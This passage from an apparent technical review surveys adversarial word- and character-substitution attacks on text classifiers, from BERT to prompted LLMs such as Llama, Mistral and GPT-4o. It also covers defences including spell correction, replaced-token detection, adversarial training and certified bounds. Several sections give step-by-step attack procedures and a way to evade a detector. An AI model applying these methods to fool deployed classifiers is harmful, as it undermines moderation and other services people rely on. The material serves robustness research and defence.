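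People needed far fewer attempts than algorithms, although the count leaves out the queries used to produce the colours. The study also doesn't show what people could achieve with as many attempts as an algorithm, since asking anyone to try thousands of versions of a review would be impractical.

One example helps explain how TextFooler could score well on labels but poorly on meaning. In a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies", TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which on its own turns the criticism into praise. Raters still gave the altered review the most negative sentiment score possible, presumably because the rest of it was hostile. The swap would therefore pass this test even though it would fail Hauser and colleagues' test.

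### How robust was BERT?

The titles of the papers show the disagreement plainly. Jin and colleagues asked *Is BERT Really Robust?* and reported success rates around 90%, while Hauser and colleagues answered "BERT is Robust!". Part of the difference comes from the small steps by which TextFooler's texts can drift away from the original. Hauser and colleagues prevented this by comparing every version with the original, and then raised the thresholds:

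| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success rate, AG's News | Success rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878, to the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, to the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, to the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, to the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, to the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Preventing the drift, without changing the thresholds, cut the success rate on AG's News by 60 percentage points. Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler's substitutes were rare words. In the AG's News training data, the median substitute occurred 18 times, while the median replaced word occurred 736 times. They concluded that the attacks succeed mainly by feeding the model poor data.

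They also rejected Morris and colleagues' thresholds, because workers had approved many swaps with similarities below 0.9 and 0.98, all of which TFAdjusted discards. TFAdjusted's success rates of 5% to 15% may therefore understate how many valid examples exist. However, texts with an average rating of about 4 still include some that readers would reject.

BERT was more robust to true synonyms than the original success rates suggested, but even under Morris and colleagues' strict rules, the attack fooled it on about one IMDB review in seven. The original rates are still relevant to an attacker who only needs readers to get the general message, since TextFooler's reviews mostly kept their sentiment. However, readers found most of the texts suspicious.

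### Later attacks and automatic judges

Some later results are more favourable to the attackers. *PromptRobust* (2023) altered instructions given to large language models, tuning each attack to preserve their meaning. Five volunteers judged 100 of the altered instructions and accepted at least 85% as having the same meaning as the originals. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), human judges and GPT-4 both preferred texts whose substitutes came from a large language model to those produced by older attacks.

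Other attacks still often change the meaning of the text. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a competition entry that scored well on automatic measures. Human judges found that 7% of the sampled texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% made no sense. The sample was a hard case because all of it came from a fact-checking dataset and almost all of it targeted a model trained to resist attacks. The entry's developers attributed much of the change in meaning to the masked language model's substitutes, which could include antonyms.

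Language models have begun to replace the human judges. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of altered texts for naturalness, grammar and meaning, using 166 cases in which all three tested attacks had succeeded. The model was instructed to judge whether the original and altered texts had "similar meanings", which is close to the wording that Morris and colleagues had warned against. In *LBA* (2026), Guo, Zhong and colleagues also used a language model to assess their attack, and reported that its texts kept their meaning better than those of rival attacks. The attack still uses the Universal Sentence Encoder and LanguageTool to select texts, though Chiang and Lee had found both unreliable.

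Some studies use no human judges. *destroR* (2025), which attacks Bangla classifiers, relies on a minimum sentence similarity score and acknowledges that the score can be too high for very short texts. It does not yet include a check with human readers on whether the successful attacks preserve meaning.

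## Defences: spelling correction, adversarial training and certified bounds

A spelling corrector placed in front of a classifier undoes most of TextBugger's edits. Li and colleagues ran texts altered by TextBugger and DeepWordBug through Microsoft Azure's context-aware spell checker, then compared each attack's success rate against each classification service before and after correction.

| Victim | Texts | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
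|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS | IMDB | 100.0% → 20.8% | 68.1% → 9.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | IMDB | 100.0% → 32.2% | 56.3% → 15.9% |
| IBM Watson | IMDB | 97.1% → 27.1% | 34.5% → 12.2% |
| Facebook fastText | IMDB | 85.4% → 21.1% | 67.0% → 13.6% |
| Google Cloud | IMDB | 70.1% → 22.2% | 43.6% → 15.9% |
| Google Perspective | Toxic comments | 60.1% → 35.6% | 33.5% → 16.5% |

The spell checker reversed fewer than 10% of TextBugger's whole-word swaps, because the substitutes are correctly spelled. TextBugger seldom used such swaps, but Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could use more of them. TextBugger also selected its edits without the checker in place. An attacker who could query the checker and the service together would presumably do better.

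### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues trained a network to recognise misspelled words before they reach the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. A bidirectional LSTM then predicts the correct word from a list of 10,000.

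Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling words that are not on the list. The table shows the results for BERT on SST, with an open-source spell checker for comparison. The word error rate is the share of words that the corrector gets wrong in heavily misspelled text.

| Defence | Word error rate | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
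| Spell checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words left as typed | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed to a larger recogniser | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words replaced by "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The most accurate recogniser was not the best defence. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this, and BERT's general weakness to typos, to the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. They generated every possible typo of a word and counted the distinct results that reached BERT. Leaving unknown words as typed gave 30 distinct results per 100 typos, using the larger recogniser gave 15, and replacing unknown words with "a" gave 11.

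The replacement with "a" lowered clean accuracy by two points on SST and by five on a small test of paraphrase detection, where the recogniser changed some correctly spelled names. The attack also never changed a word's first or last letter, and the recogniser depends most on those letters. HotFlip can change them, so these results may not hold against it.

### Detecting swapped words

Synonym swaps need a different kind of filter. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a language model whose pre-training suits the task. One network replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network learns to identify the replacements. RTD-Guard uses the second network without further training:

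1. Score every token by how likely it is to be a replacement.
2. Mask the five most suspicious tokens.
3. Query the victim with the original text and the masked one.
4. Flag the text if the confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3.

An attack on one news item changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", which moved BERT's label from Sci/Tech (0.97) to World (0.54). Masking the suspicious tokens restored the Sci/Tech label (0.96). Masking a few odd-looking words in an unaltered text usually has little effect.

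Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on texts that had fooled BERT. The table gives the share of these texts the detector caught when they set the threshold to flag 10% of unaltered texts.

| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
| IMDB | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Yelp | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |

RTD-Guard detects adversarial texts without changing the victim classifier, so its drawback is false alarms. If 10 in every 1,000 texts were adversarial, the detector, set to a 10% false positive rate, would catch nearly all 10 but also flag 99 of the 990 harmless texts. It takes 35 seconds to check 2,444 news items, compared with 384 seconds for a detector that deletes each word in turn.

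The test used ready-made adversarial texts, so none of the attacks had to evade the detector. ELECTRA is public, and an attacker could use it to reject any substitute that looks suspicious. This would leave fewer substitutes to choose from, but the published detection rates don't show how much less often the attacks would succeed.

### Retraining on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Most papers that introduced an attack also report retraining a classifier on the adversarial examples the attack produced, then attacking the retrained model.

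| Attack | Victim and dataset | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Character CNN with LSTM, AG's News | Success rate | 98.16% | 69.32% |
| Genetic | LSTM, IMDB | Success rate | 97% | No improvement |
| TextFooler | BERT, MR | After-attack accuracy | 11.5% | 18.7% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, MultiNLI | After-attack accuracy | 7.9% | 23.1% |

Assuming retraining left BERT's clean accuracy unchanged, it reduced TextFooler's success rate from 87% to about 78% and BERT-Attack's from 91% to about 73%. HotFlip's success rate fell the most, but HotFlip still fooled the model on more than two thirds of the texts the model had classified correctly.

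Ebrahimi and colleagues generated new adversarial examples throughout training. To save time, they flipped 20% of a text's characters at once, using a single gradient. Training on random flips lowered the attack's success rate only to 95.63%, and training with Miyato and colleagues' embedding noise lowered it to 87.43%. Training on HotFlip's examples also reduced the error rate on clean text from 8.27% to 7.65%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness mainly to the test attack's beam search, which is stronger than the quick method used in training.

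Pruthi and colleagues had less success with BERT. They repeatedly added new adversarial misspellings to the training data until accuracy under attack stopped improving, but this only raised accuracy after one edit from 45.8% to 47.0%. The model had learned to handle the misspellings in its training data but not misspellings of other words.

Training on random synonym swaps helped more on short texts than on long ones. Jia and colleagues added four randomly altered versions of each training text, then ran the genetic attack on the trained models. Accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2% for a CNN on IMDB, and from 40.5% to 68.5% for a simple model on SNLI. A few random versions cover a much larger share of the possible changes to an eight-word hypothesis than to a long review.

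### Why old examples overstate the gain

Li and colleagues reported a much larger improvement for TextBugger. They added 2,000 altered texts to each model's training data, and the attack's success rate against a CNN on IMDB fell from about 90% to 15.7%. However, they measured the 15.7% on adversarial texts they had already generated, without running the attack again.

Suppose three different edits to a review would each fool the original model. The attack stops after finding the first one, and retraining corrects the model's answer for that edit but not for the other two. The attack appears to fail if researchers only test the retrained model on the old edited review, but if they run the attack again, it finds the second edit and succeeds.

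Testing a retrained model on old adversarial examples measures whether they transfer from the original model, and such examples often transfer poorly even without a defence. In Li and colleagues' tests, IMDB reviews altered to fool a logistic regression model or an LSTM fooled an ordinary CNN only 20.3% and 23.8% of the time. The retrained CNN's 15.7% is not much lower. Some of the gain may be real, since a retrained copy should share more weaknesses with the original than a different kind of model would. Samanta and Mehta's large improvement after retraining also came from a fixed set of altered texts.

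An attack can miss weaknesses even when it is run afresh against the defended model. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained a character-level model on adversarial examples generated by HotFlip and allowed up to three typos per sentence. The model's accuracy was 74.9% when HotFlip attacked it, but 25.8% when they tried every permitted combination of typos.

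### Proving that no substitution works

Testing every combination of substitutions is rarely possible. A text with twenty replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible versions, and testing them all at a million queries per second would take about 116 years.

Certified robustness replaces the search for successful attacks with a proof that no permitted change can alter the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Jia et al. and Huang et al. independently adapted interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. It replaces each number in the network with a range certain to contain every value that the permitted changes could produce.

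Here is an invented example in which a review contains "good" and the attacker may replace it with "great" or "fine". Each word has an embedding of two numbers:

| Word | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| great | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Whichever word the attacker chooses, x1 lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose that the network computes two hidden values, setting any negative result to zero, and then a score that is positive for a positive review:

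h1 = max(0, 2 × x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, 2 × x2 − x1)

score = h1 − 3 × h2

To find the lowest possible h1, take the lowest x1 and the highest x2, because x2 counts against it. The other limits follow in the same way:

| Value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 | 2 × 1.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 |
| h2 | max(0, 2 × 0.2 − 1.0) = 0 | 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| score | 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1.8 − 3 × 0 = 1.8 |

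The score can't fall below 0.2, so the review stays positive. The real scores for the three words are 1.4, 1.6 and 0.9. The lower limit is well below all of them because it combines the x1 of "fine" with the x2 of "great", and no word has both. If the last line subtracted 5 × h2 instead of 3 × h2, the lower limit would be −0.2 and the proof would fail, although the real scores would be the same. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean an attack exists.

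With 20 replaceable words, the calculation starts from 20 sets of ranges instead of one, but it still takes only one pass through the network. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

### What the interval proofs achieved

Ordinary networks produce ranges too wide to be useful, so both teams trained their models to keep them narrow. They combined the usual loss with the worst loss that the ranges permit. Jia and colleagues also let the network adjust its word embeddings so that the ranges fitted the synonyms more closely. These are their results for a CNN on IMDB:

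| Training | Clean accuracy | Under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With interval bounds | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true accuracy against the best possible attack lies between the last two figures, so it is known to within a point for the second model. Clean accuracy fell by eight points. An LSTM's certified accuracy was lower, at 63.0%, perhaps because the ranges widen at each of its many steps.

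Huang and colleagues limited the attacker to three typos. Separate ranges for each position would also cover texts with every letter changed, so they took every text with exactly one change and tripled its distance from the original in embedding space. The region spanned by the original and these stretched points contains every text with up to three changes. Their method computes the first layer's ranges from these points and then proceeds as in the example above.

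The next table gives accuracies for their small convolutional networks, with up to three changes on SST and two on AG's News. The last column counts a text only if the model classifies every permitted version correctly.

| Model | Training | Clean | Under HotFlip | All versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, characters | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
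| SST, characters | Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, words | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, words | Interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG's News, characters | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| AG's News, characters | Interval bounds | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Interval training had by far its largest advantage against character substitutions on SST, where a sentence could have up to 1.4 million versions. Synonym substitution allowed at most 5,136 versions, and HotFlip missed few of the damaging ones. Against synonyms, adversarial training did nearly as well as interval training and lost less accuracy on unaltered text.

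The ranges tend to widen with every layer, which makes the method hard to apply to large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges became too loose to certify anything for BERT.

### Random synonyms and a majority vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses a form of randomised smoothing. It makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each with random synonyms, and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. The method treats the classifier as a black box, using only its outputs, so it works with BERT.

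The proof depends on how much two words' lists of random substitutes overlap. Suppose that an attacker replaces "good" with "great", and that the two words each have ten substitutes, eight of which they share. If the method draws each substitute with equal probability, 80% of the random copies can be the same before and after the attack. The swap can therefore change the vote by at most 20 percentage points. For several swaps, the limit is:

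largest change in the vote = 1 − (overlap for word 1 × overlap for word 2 × …)

If 90% of the copies of the original text get the label "positive" and every overlap is 80%, the guarantee runs out at the third swap:

| Words swapped | Largest change | Lowest possible vote for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 70% |
| 2 | 36 points | 54% |
| 3 | 49 points | 41% |

The guarantee applies only when the attacker swaps words for synonyms on the defender's lists, so it doesn't cover typos, inserted words or synonyms missing from the lists. It also assumes that the listed synonyms preserve the correct label. The defender has to estimate the vote from a limited number of copies, which leaves a small chance of error and still requires many runs of the classifier for each text.

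Longer lists can increase the overlap, but they also bring in unrelated words. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* gives this as the reason SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as the researchers tuned it for robustness. *Text-CRS* (2023) criticises earlier smoothing methods for treating all synonyms as equally likely, and gives closer synonyms a higher probability.

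### Bounding slope and curvature

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, returned to CNNs and LSTMs with a different kind of bound. An earlier method, GBM, limits how steeply the network's output can change as the word embeddings change. S-GBT also limits the curvature, which is how quickly that slope can itself change. For a single input number that moves by d, their bound is:

change in output ≤ (largest slope × d) + ½ × (largest curvature × d²)

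If the slope never exceeds 0.5 and d is 1, the output can change by at most 0.5. Including the curvature term, with a largest curvature of 0.4, raises this bound to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Because the term can only loosen the bound, any benefit must come from its effect on training, where S-GBT penalises both slope and curvature.

Bouri and colleagues attacked the trained models with PWWS, the genetic attack and particle swarm optimisation, using 1,000 correctly classified texts from each dataset.

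| Victim | Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary → S-GBT | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | IMDB | 89.7% → 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | IMDB | 89.1% → 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| CNN | Yahoo! Answers | 72.6% → 63.3% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Yahoo! Answers | 74.7% → 66.4% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.8% |

Bouri and colleagues' figure of 90.7%, compared with 67.3% for GBM, is accuracy under one attack. They describe it as certified robust accuracy, but a stronger attack could lower it. It also excludes texts that the model misclassified before the attack. The CNN classified about 57% of all Yahoo texts correctly under attack (0.907 × 63.3%).

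If GBM's 67.3% also leaves out such texts, the same conversion gives 49%, and S-GBT's lead shrinks to about eight points. But GBM's figure may already cover all texts. The paper's figures for interval training on IMDB, about 76%, are close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured on all texts, and none of the rival methods is more accurate under attack than on clean text. If GBM's figure does cover all texts, GBM was more robust than S-GBT on Yahoo, at 67% against 57%, and it kept the CNN's clean accuracy at 72.8%.

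## Word and character attacks on newer classifiers, 2021 to 2026

Bouri and colleagues tested their defence against PWWS, the genetic attack and the particle swarm attack, which all need the victim model's confidence scores. Many online services return only a label, and a language model that classifies texts by answering a prompt usually returns only words. From December 2020, researchers developed attacks that need only the label. Later attacks send nothing to the victim model until the altered texts are finished.

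### Attacks that see only the label

Maheshwary and colleagues' hard-label attack first changes a text heavily enough to fool the victim, then uses a genetic algorithm to bring it closer to the original. Among the texts that still fool the victim, the algorithm selects those most similar to the original, whereas Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm selects those that most reduce the victim's confidence. The attacker can measure similarity with a sentence encoder, and so needs only the victim's predicted label to check that a text is still misclassified.

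Take an invented negative review, "a dull story with weak acting and a silly ending":

1. Replace random words with random synonyms until the label changes, up to 30% of the words. "A drab tale with feeble acting and a silly ending" comes out positive.
2. Restore original words, starting with those that make the text most similar to the original, for as long as the label stays wrong. "Story" can go back, but restoring "dull" as well would correct the label.
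3. For each remaining substitute, look for a better one among the original word's 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours. Combine the resulting texts by crossover, drop those that no longer fool the victim, and repeat for up to 100 rounds.

Against BERT on IMDB, the first step alone changed 20.1% of the words. The second step cut this to 6.0% and the third to 3.1%.

| Dataset | BERT's accuracy | After TextFooler | After the hard-label attack | Words changed (TextFooler / hard-label) |
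|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.0% | 13.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% / 3.1% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 5.8% | 22.0% / 12.2% |
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 16.7% / 10.7% |
| SNLI | 89.1% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 18.5% / 16.7% |

Surprisingly, the attack did better on three of the four datasets despite having less information. This is probably partly because it searches for much longer. Maheshwary and colleagues report no query counts, but their settings allow thousands of queries per text. The attack also has no minimum sentence similarity, whereas TextFooler's code required 0.878. It keeps the most similar text it can find, and the average similarity was 0.89 on IMDB but only 0.45 on SNLI. In one inference example, the attack changed "ski resorts" to "skating resorts" in the hypothesis, and BERT switched from entailment to neutral, which is the correct answer for the new hypothesis.

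Later hard-label attacks are designed to use fewer queries. LBA, the 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, must find its synonym swaps within a fixed number of queries.

### Attacks prepared without any queries

Transfer attacks can prepare their texts without any queries to the victim, but TextFooler's film reviews had hardly transferred to BERT at all. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, combined several models and kept changing words after the first success. To attack BERT, they used ALBERT and RoBERTa, which are related to BERT, together with an LSTM and a CNN. The attack measures the four models' combined confidence in the correct label:

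confidence = w(1) × margin(1) + … + w(4) × margin(4)

Each margin is one model's probability for the correct label minus its highest probability for any other label. The weights w determine how much each model counts. The attack works as follows:

1. Generate many random sets of weights and pick four that differ strongly from one another.
2. For one set of weights, delete each word in turn to measure its importance.
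3. Replace the words in that order, each time with the synonym that most reduces the combined confidence, until the text exceeds a loose limit on changes (0.20).
4. Put back the original words that matter least until the text meets the real limit (0.15).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times for each set of weights, which gives 40 candidates.
6. Make a few further synonym swaps in each candidate, average the models' confidence over the results, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest averages.

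The last step is meant to remove texts that only work with one exact wording. The attacker then sends the ten texts to the victim model, and the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies at least one. Liu and colleagues compared this method with attacks that could make 100 queries per text. The table shows success rates against BERT.

| Dataset | SEP-Attack, 10 queries | Best rival, 100 queries | TextFooler, 100 queries |
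|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 70.2% | 63.1% | 47.1% |
| AG's News | 58.8% | 40.5% | 18.8% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 45.9% | 14.8% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 45.4% | 7.1% |

The limit of 100 queries puts TextFooler at a severe disadvantage, because it needs over 200 just to rank the words of an average IMDB review. Without a limit, its success rate against BERT on IMDB was 85%. SEP-Attack also makes heavy changes to the text. If its limit of 0.15 is a share of words, it can change about 32 words in an average IMDB review, while TextFooler changed about 13. The attacker also needs four models already trained for the victim's task.

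Choosing the final ten carefully made little difference, raising the success rate on AG's News from 58.4% to 58.8%. One table shows a rise from 92.7% to 99.1% on Yelp, but the 99.1% is probably a copying error, because the main results list 93.0% for Yelp and 99.1% for IMDB.

The attack also fooled two commercial sentiment services on 100 Yelp reviews, Google Cloud's 75.3% of the time and Alibaba Cloud's 64.1% of the time.

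### Gradients return

HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a swap, but the estimate can be poor because a swap is a large step. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) made the step gradual in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Their attack gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary, adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent, and then draws real tokens from them.

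A classifier can process such a mixture because its first layer only looks up embeddings, and embeddings can be averaged. Suppose that "good" has the embedding (2.0, 1.0), "great" (2.6, 1.8) and "bad" (1.2, 0.4), and that a position is 70% "good", 20% "great" and 10% "bad":

0.7 × (2.0, 1.0) + 0.2 × (2.6, 1.8) + 0.1 × (1.2, 0.4) = (2.04, 1.10)

No word has this embedding, which was the problem with the fast gradient sign method. It doesn't matter here because the attack draws one of the three words according to their probabilities instead of looking for the nearest word.

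The classifier might still respond differently to a mixture than to a real word. The attack therefore trains on random samples that lean towards a single token, using a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

p(j) = e^((θ(j) + g(j)) / T) / (sum of e^((θ(v) + g(v)) / T) over all tokens v)

Here θ(j) is the adjustable number for token j, g(j) is random noise, and T is a temperature. Lower temperatures bring each sample closer to a one-hot vector. θ starts at 12 or 15 for the original token and 0 for all others. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%.

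The attack minimises the average of this loss over the samples:

loss = margin loss + λ1 × fluency penalty + λ2 × (1 − BERTScore)

margin loss = max(0, score of correct label − highest other score + κ)

The margin loss reaches zero when a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by at least κ. The fluency penalty is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability, and the last term is high when the text differs in meaning from the original. All three terms have gradients, so the attack can improve them together, whereas TextFooler can only accept or reject finished candidates. After 100 steps, the attack samples up to 100 actual texts and stops at the first that fools the classifier.

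Guo and colleagues also tried a transfer version of the attack. They optimised the probabilities against GPT-2, then sent BERT up to 1,000 samples per text and used only the labels it returned.

| Dataset | BERT's accuracy | After the white-box attack | After transfer from GPT-2 | Queries in transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 107 |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 43 |
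| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 116 |

On Yelp, the transfer attack did better than the attack with full access. It had ten times as many tries, and its texts were less similar to the originals (0.83 compared with 0.92).

These accuracies are lower than those BERT-Attack reported, but the comparison is indirect. Guo and colleagues write that they evaluated the earlier attacks on BERT models from TextAttack, yet their accuracies and query counts for BERT-Attack on these three datasets are identical to those in its original paper.

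The penalties also don't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. In one MultiNLI pair, the premise is that pesticide levels should not exceed certain official values. The attack changed "no assigned value" in the hypothesis to "varying assigned value", and the model's prediction changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably correct for the new hypothesis.

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies the same relaxation to character edits. It uses the relaxation to choose new sub-word pieces for vulnerable words and penalizes changes in the words' appearance and length.

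AutoPrompt (2020) uses HotFlip's original estimate to search for prompts instead of errors. It looks for tokens that, when added to an input, lead a masked language model to fill a gap with the word for the correct label. Later token searches on chat models derive from the same estimate.

### GAversary and other tests on small models

Researchers still test many new attacks on models from 2019. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduced GAversary, a genetic attack that needs the victim model's scores. Each member of its population is a list of word replacements, with up to five per text in the first generation. A child inherits each of its parents' replacements with 50% probability. Mutation then hides a random word, looks for embeddings that fit the four words on either side, and keeps the candidate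 that most favours the wrong label.

| Victim | Dataset | Clean accuracy | After BAE | After GAversary | Words changed (BAE / GAversary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | MR | 76.8% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 12.9% / 21.4% |
| LSTM | MR | 77.9% | 25.0% | 7.0% | 11.8% / 20.4% |
| BERT | MR | 84.2% | 36.5% | 19.5% | 13.7% / 20.7% |
| CNN | AG's News | 91.6% | 73.9% | 56.9% | 6.7% / 13.1% |
| LSTM | AG's News | 91.6% | 73.5% | 62.1% | 6.7% / 12.7% |
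| BERT | AG's News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 73.2% | 7.3% / 12.3% |

GAversary beat BAE on every model, but it changed nearly twice as many words and doesn't constrain part of speech or sentence similarity. It doesn't look stronger than TextFooler, which left a different copy of BERT with lower accuracy on MR while changing fewer words.

Some substitutes also cast doubt on whether the attack chooses words by their context. In a review about "figures from the real-life story", it replaced the hidden word "figures" with "numerals", which matches another sense of "figures" but is hardly suggested by the surrounding words.

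Character edits also still work on small models. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* reports that TextBugger fooled a fine-tuned DistilBERT on 79.1% of texts and a fine-tuned RoBERTa on 69.1%. DeepWordBug's rates were 57.0% and 48.9%. The task had five sentiment labels, so a shift from "positive" to "very positive" counted as a success.

### Large language models as classifiers

Adversarial GLUE (2021), an early benchmark for larger models, applied 14 attack methods to a standard set of language tasks. People checked the altered texts, and about 90% were removed because they had changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators too. Models still did far worse on the remaining texts than on the originals. A fixed test set is easy to reuse, but it can't show how a new model would fare against an attack aimed at that model.

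In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked two prompted language models directly. A hard-label attack normally gets no guidance until the label changes, so they asked the model how sure it was. They used one prompt to request up to 20 guesses and a second to request a confidence level for each, from "highest" to "lowest". The attack converts the answers into a rough probability for each label. It then tries replacing up to five randomly chosen words with counter-fitted neighbours and keeps the swaps that lower the current label's probability.

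Liu and colleagues also tried SEP-Attack on prompted models. In the table, the accuracies after SEP-Attack follow from the success rates they report.

| Model | Attack | Dataset | Accuracy before → after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Confidence elicitation | SST-2 | 90.6% → 72.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Confidence elicitation | AG's News | 61.6% → 43.1% | 30.7% |
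| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Confidence elicitation | SST-2 | 87.9% → 71.8% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Confidence elicitation | AG's News | 66.0% → 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SEP-Attack | AG's News | 81.6% → 50.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SEP-Attack | Yelp | 94.2% → 33.0% | 65.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SEP-Attack | AG's News | 75.0% → 43.8% | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SEP-Attack | Yelp | 93.6% → 25.4% | 72.9% |
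| GPT-3.5 | SEP-Attack | AG's News | 82.4% → 55.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | SEP-Attack | Yelp | 95.0% → 33.8% | 64.4% |

Asking for confidence meant the search needed far fewer queries. A successful attack on Llama took about 26 queries on SST-2, the two-label version of SST, compared with 83 and 171 for two earlier hard-label attacks. Success rates were low partly because of the five-word limit, since raising it made the attack succeed more often.

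The prompt clearly matters as well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct classified 81.6% of news items correctly in one study and 61.6% in the other, before any attack.

SEP-Attack fooled the large language models less often than it fooled BERT, against which its success rates were 58.8% on AG's News and 93.0% on Yelp. The large language models may not be more robust, because the attack was built on models that included two close relatives of BERT, and adversarial texts transfer better between similar models. An attack built on other large language models might fool them more often.

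*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in September 2025. Its own attack, TDOA, takes 50 texts labelled by the victim model, groups them into three broad clusters, and trains a small stand-in model on them. It then swaps in synonyms to push each text towards the cluster furthest from its meaning, and sends the victim the best one or five versions. The table gives success rates on tweets with six emotion labels and film reviews with five sentiment labels (SST-5).

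| Attack | GPT-4o, emotion | GPT-4.1, emotion | GPT-4o, SST-5 | GPT-4.1, SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence elicitation | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| TDOA, one query | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| TDOA, five queries | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |

The query counts leave out the 50 queries that label the training texts. The newer model, GPT-4.1, was easier to fool in every column.

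The fine-grained labels probably explain much of why these rates are higher than those for Llama and Mistral. Confidence elicitation succeeded on less than 20% of texts when the labels were positive and negative. With five labels, a small change of wording can reasonably move a review from "negative" to "very negative". The stand-in model also had very little training, since 50 texts in batches of 32 would have given it only six updates over three passes through the data. Some of TDOA's successes may therefore come from labels that almost any rewording would change. Having GPT-4o paraphrase each text first lowered the one-query rate on emotion labels from 40.8% to 21.4% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% for GPT-4.1.

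Studies also define success rate differently. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), which runs TextFooler, divides the number of successes by the number of all texts, including those the model already got wrong, so the success rate against a model with 80% accuracy cannot exceed 80%.

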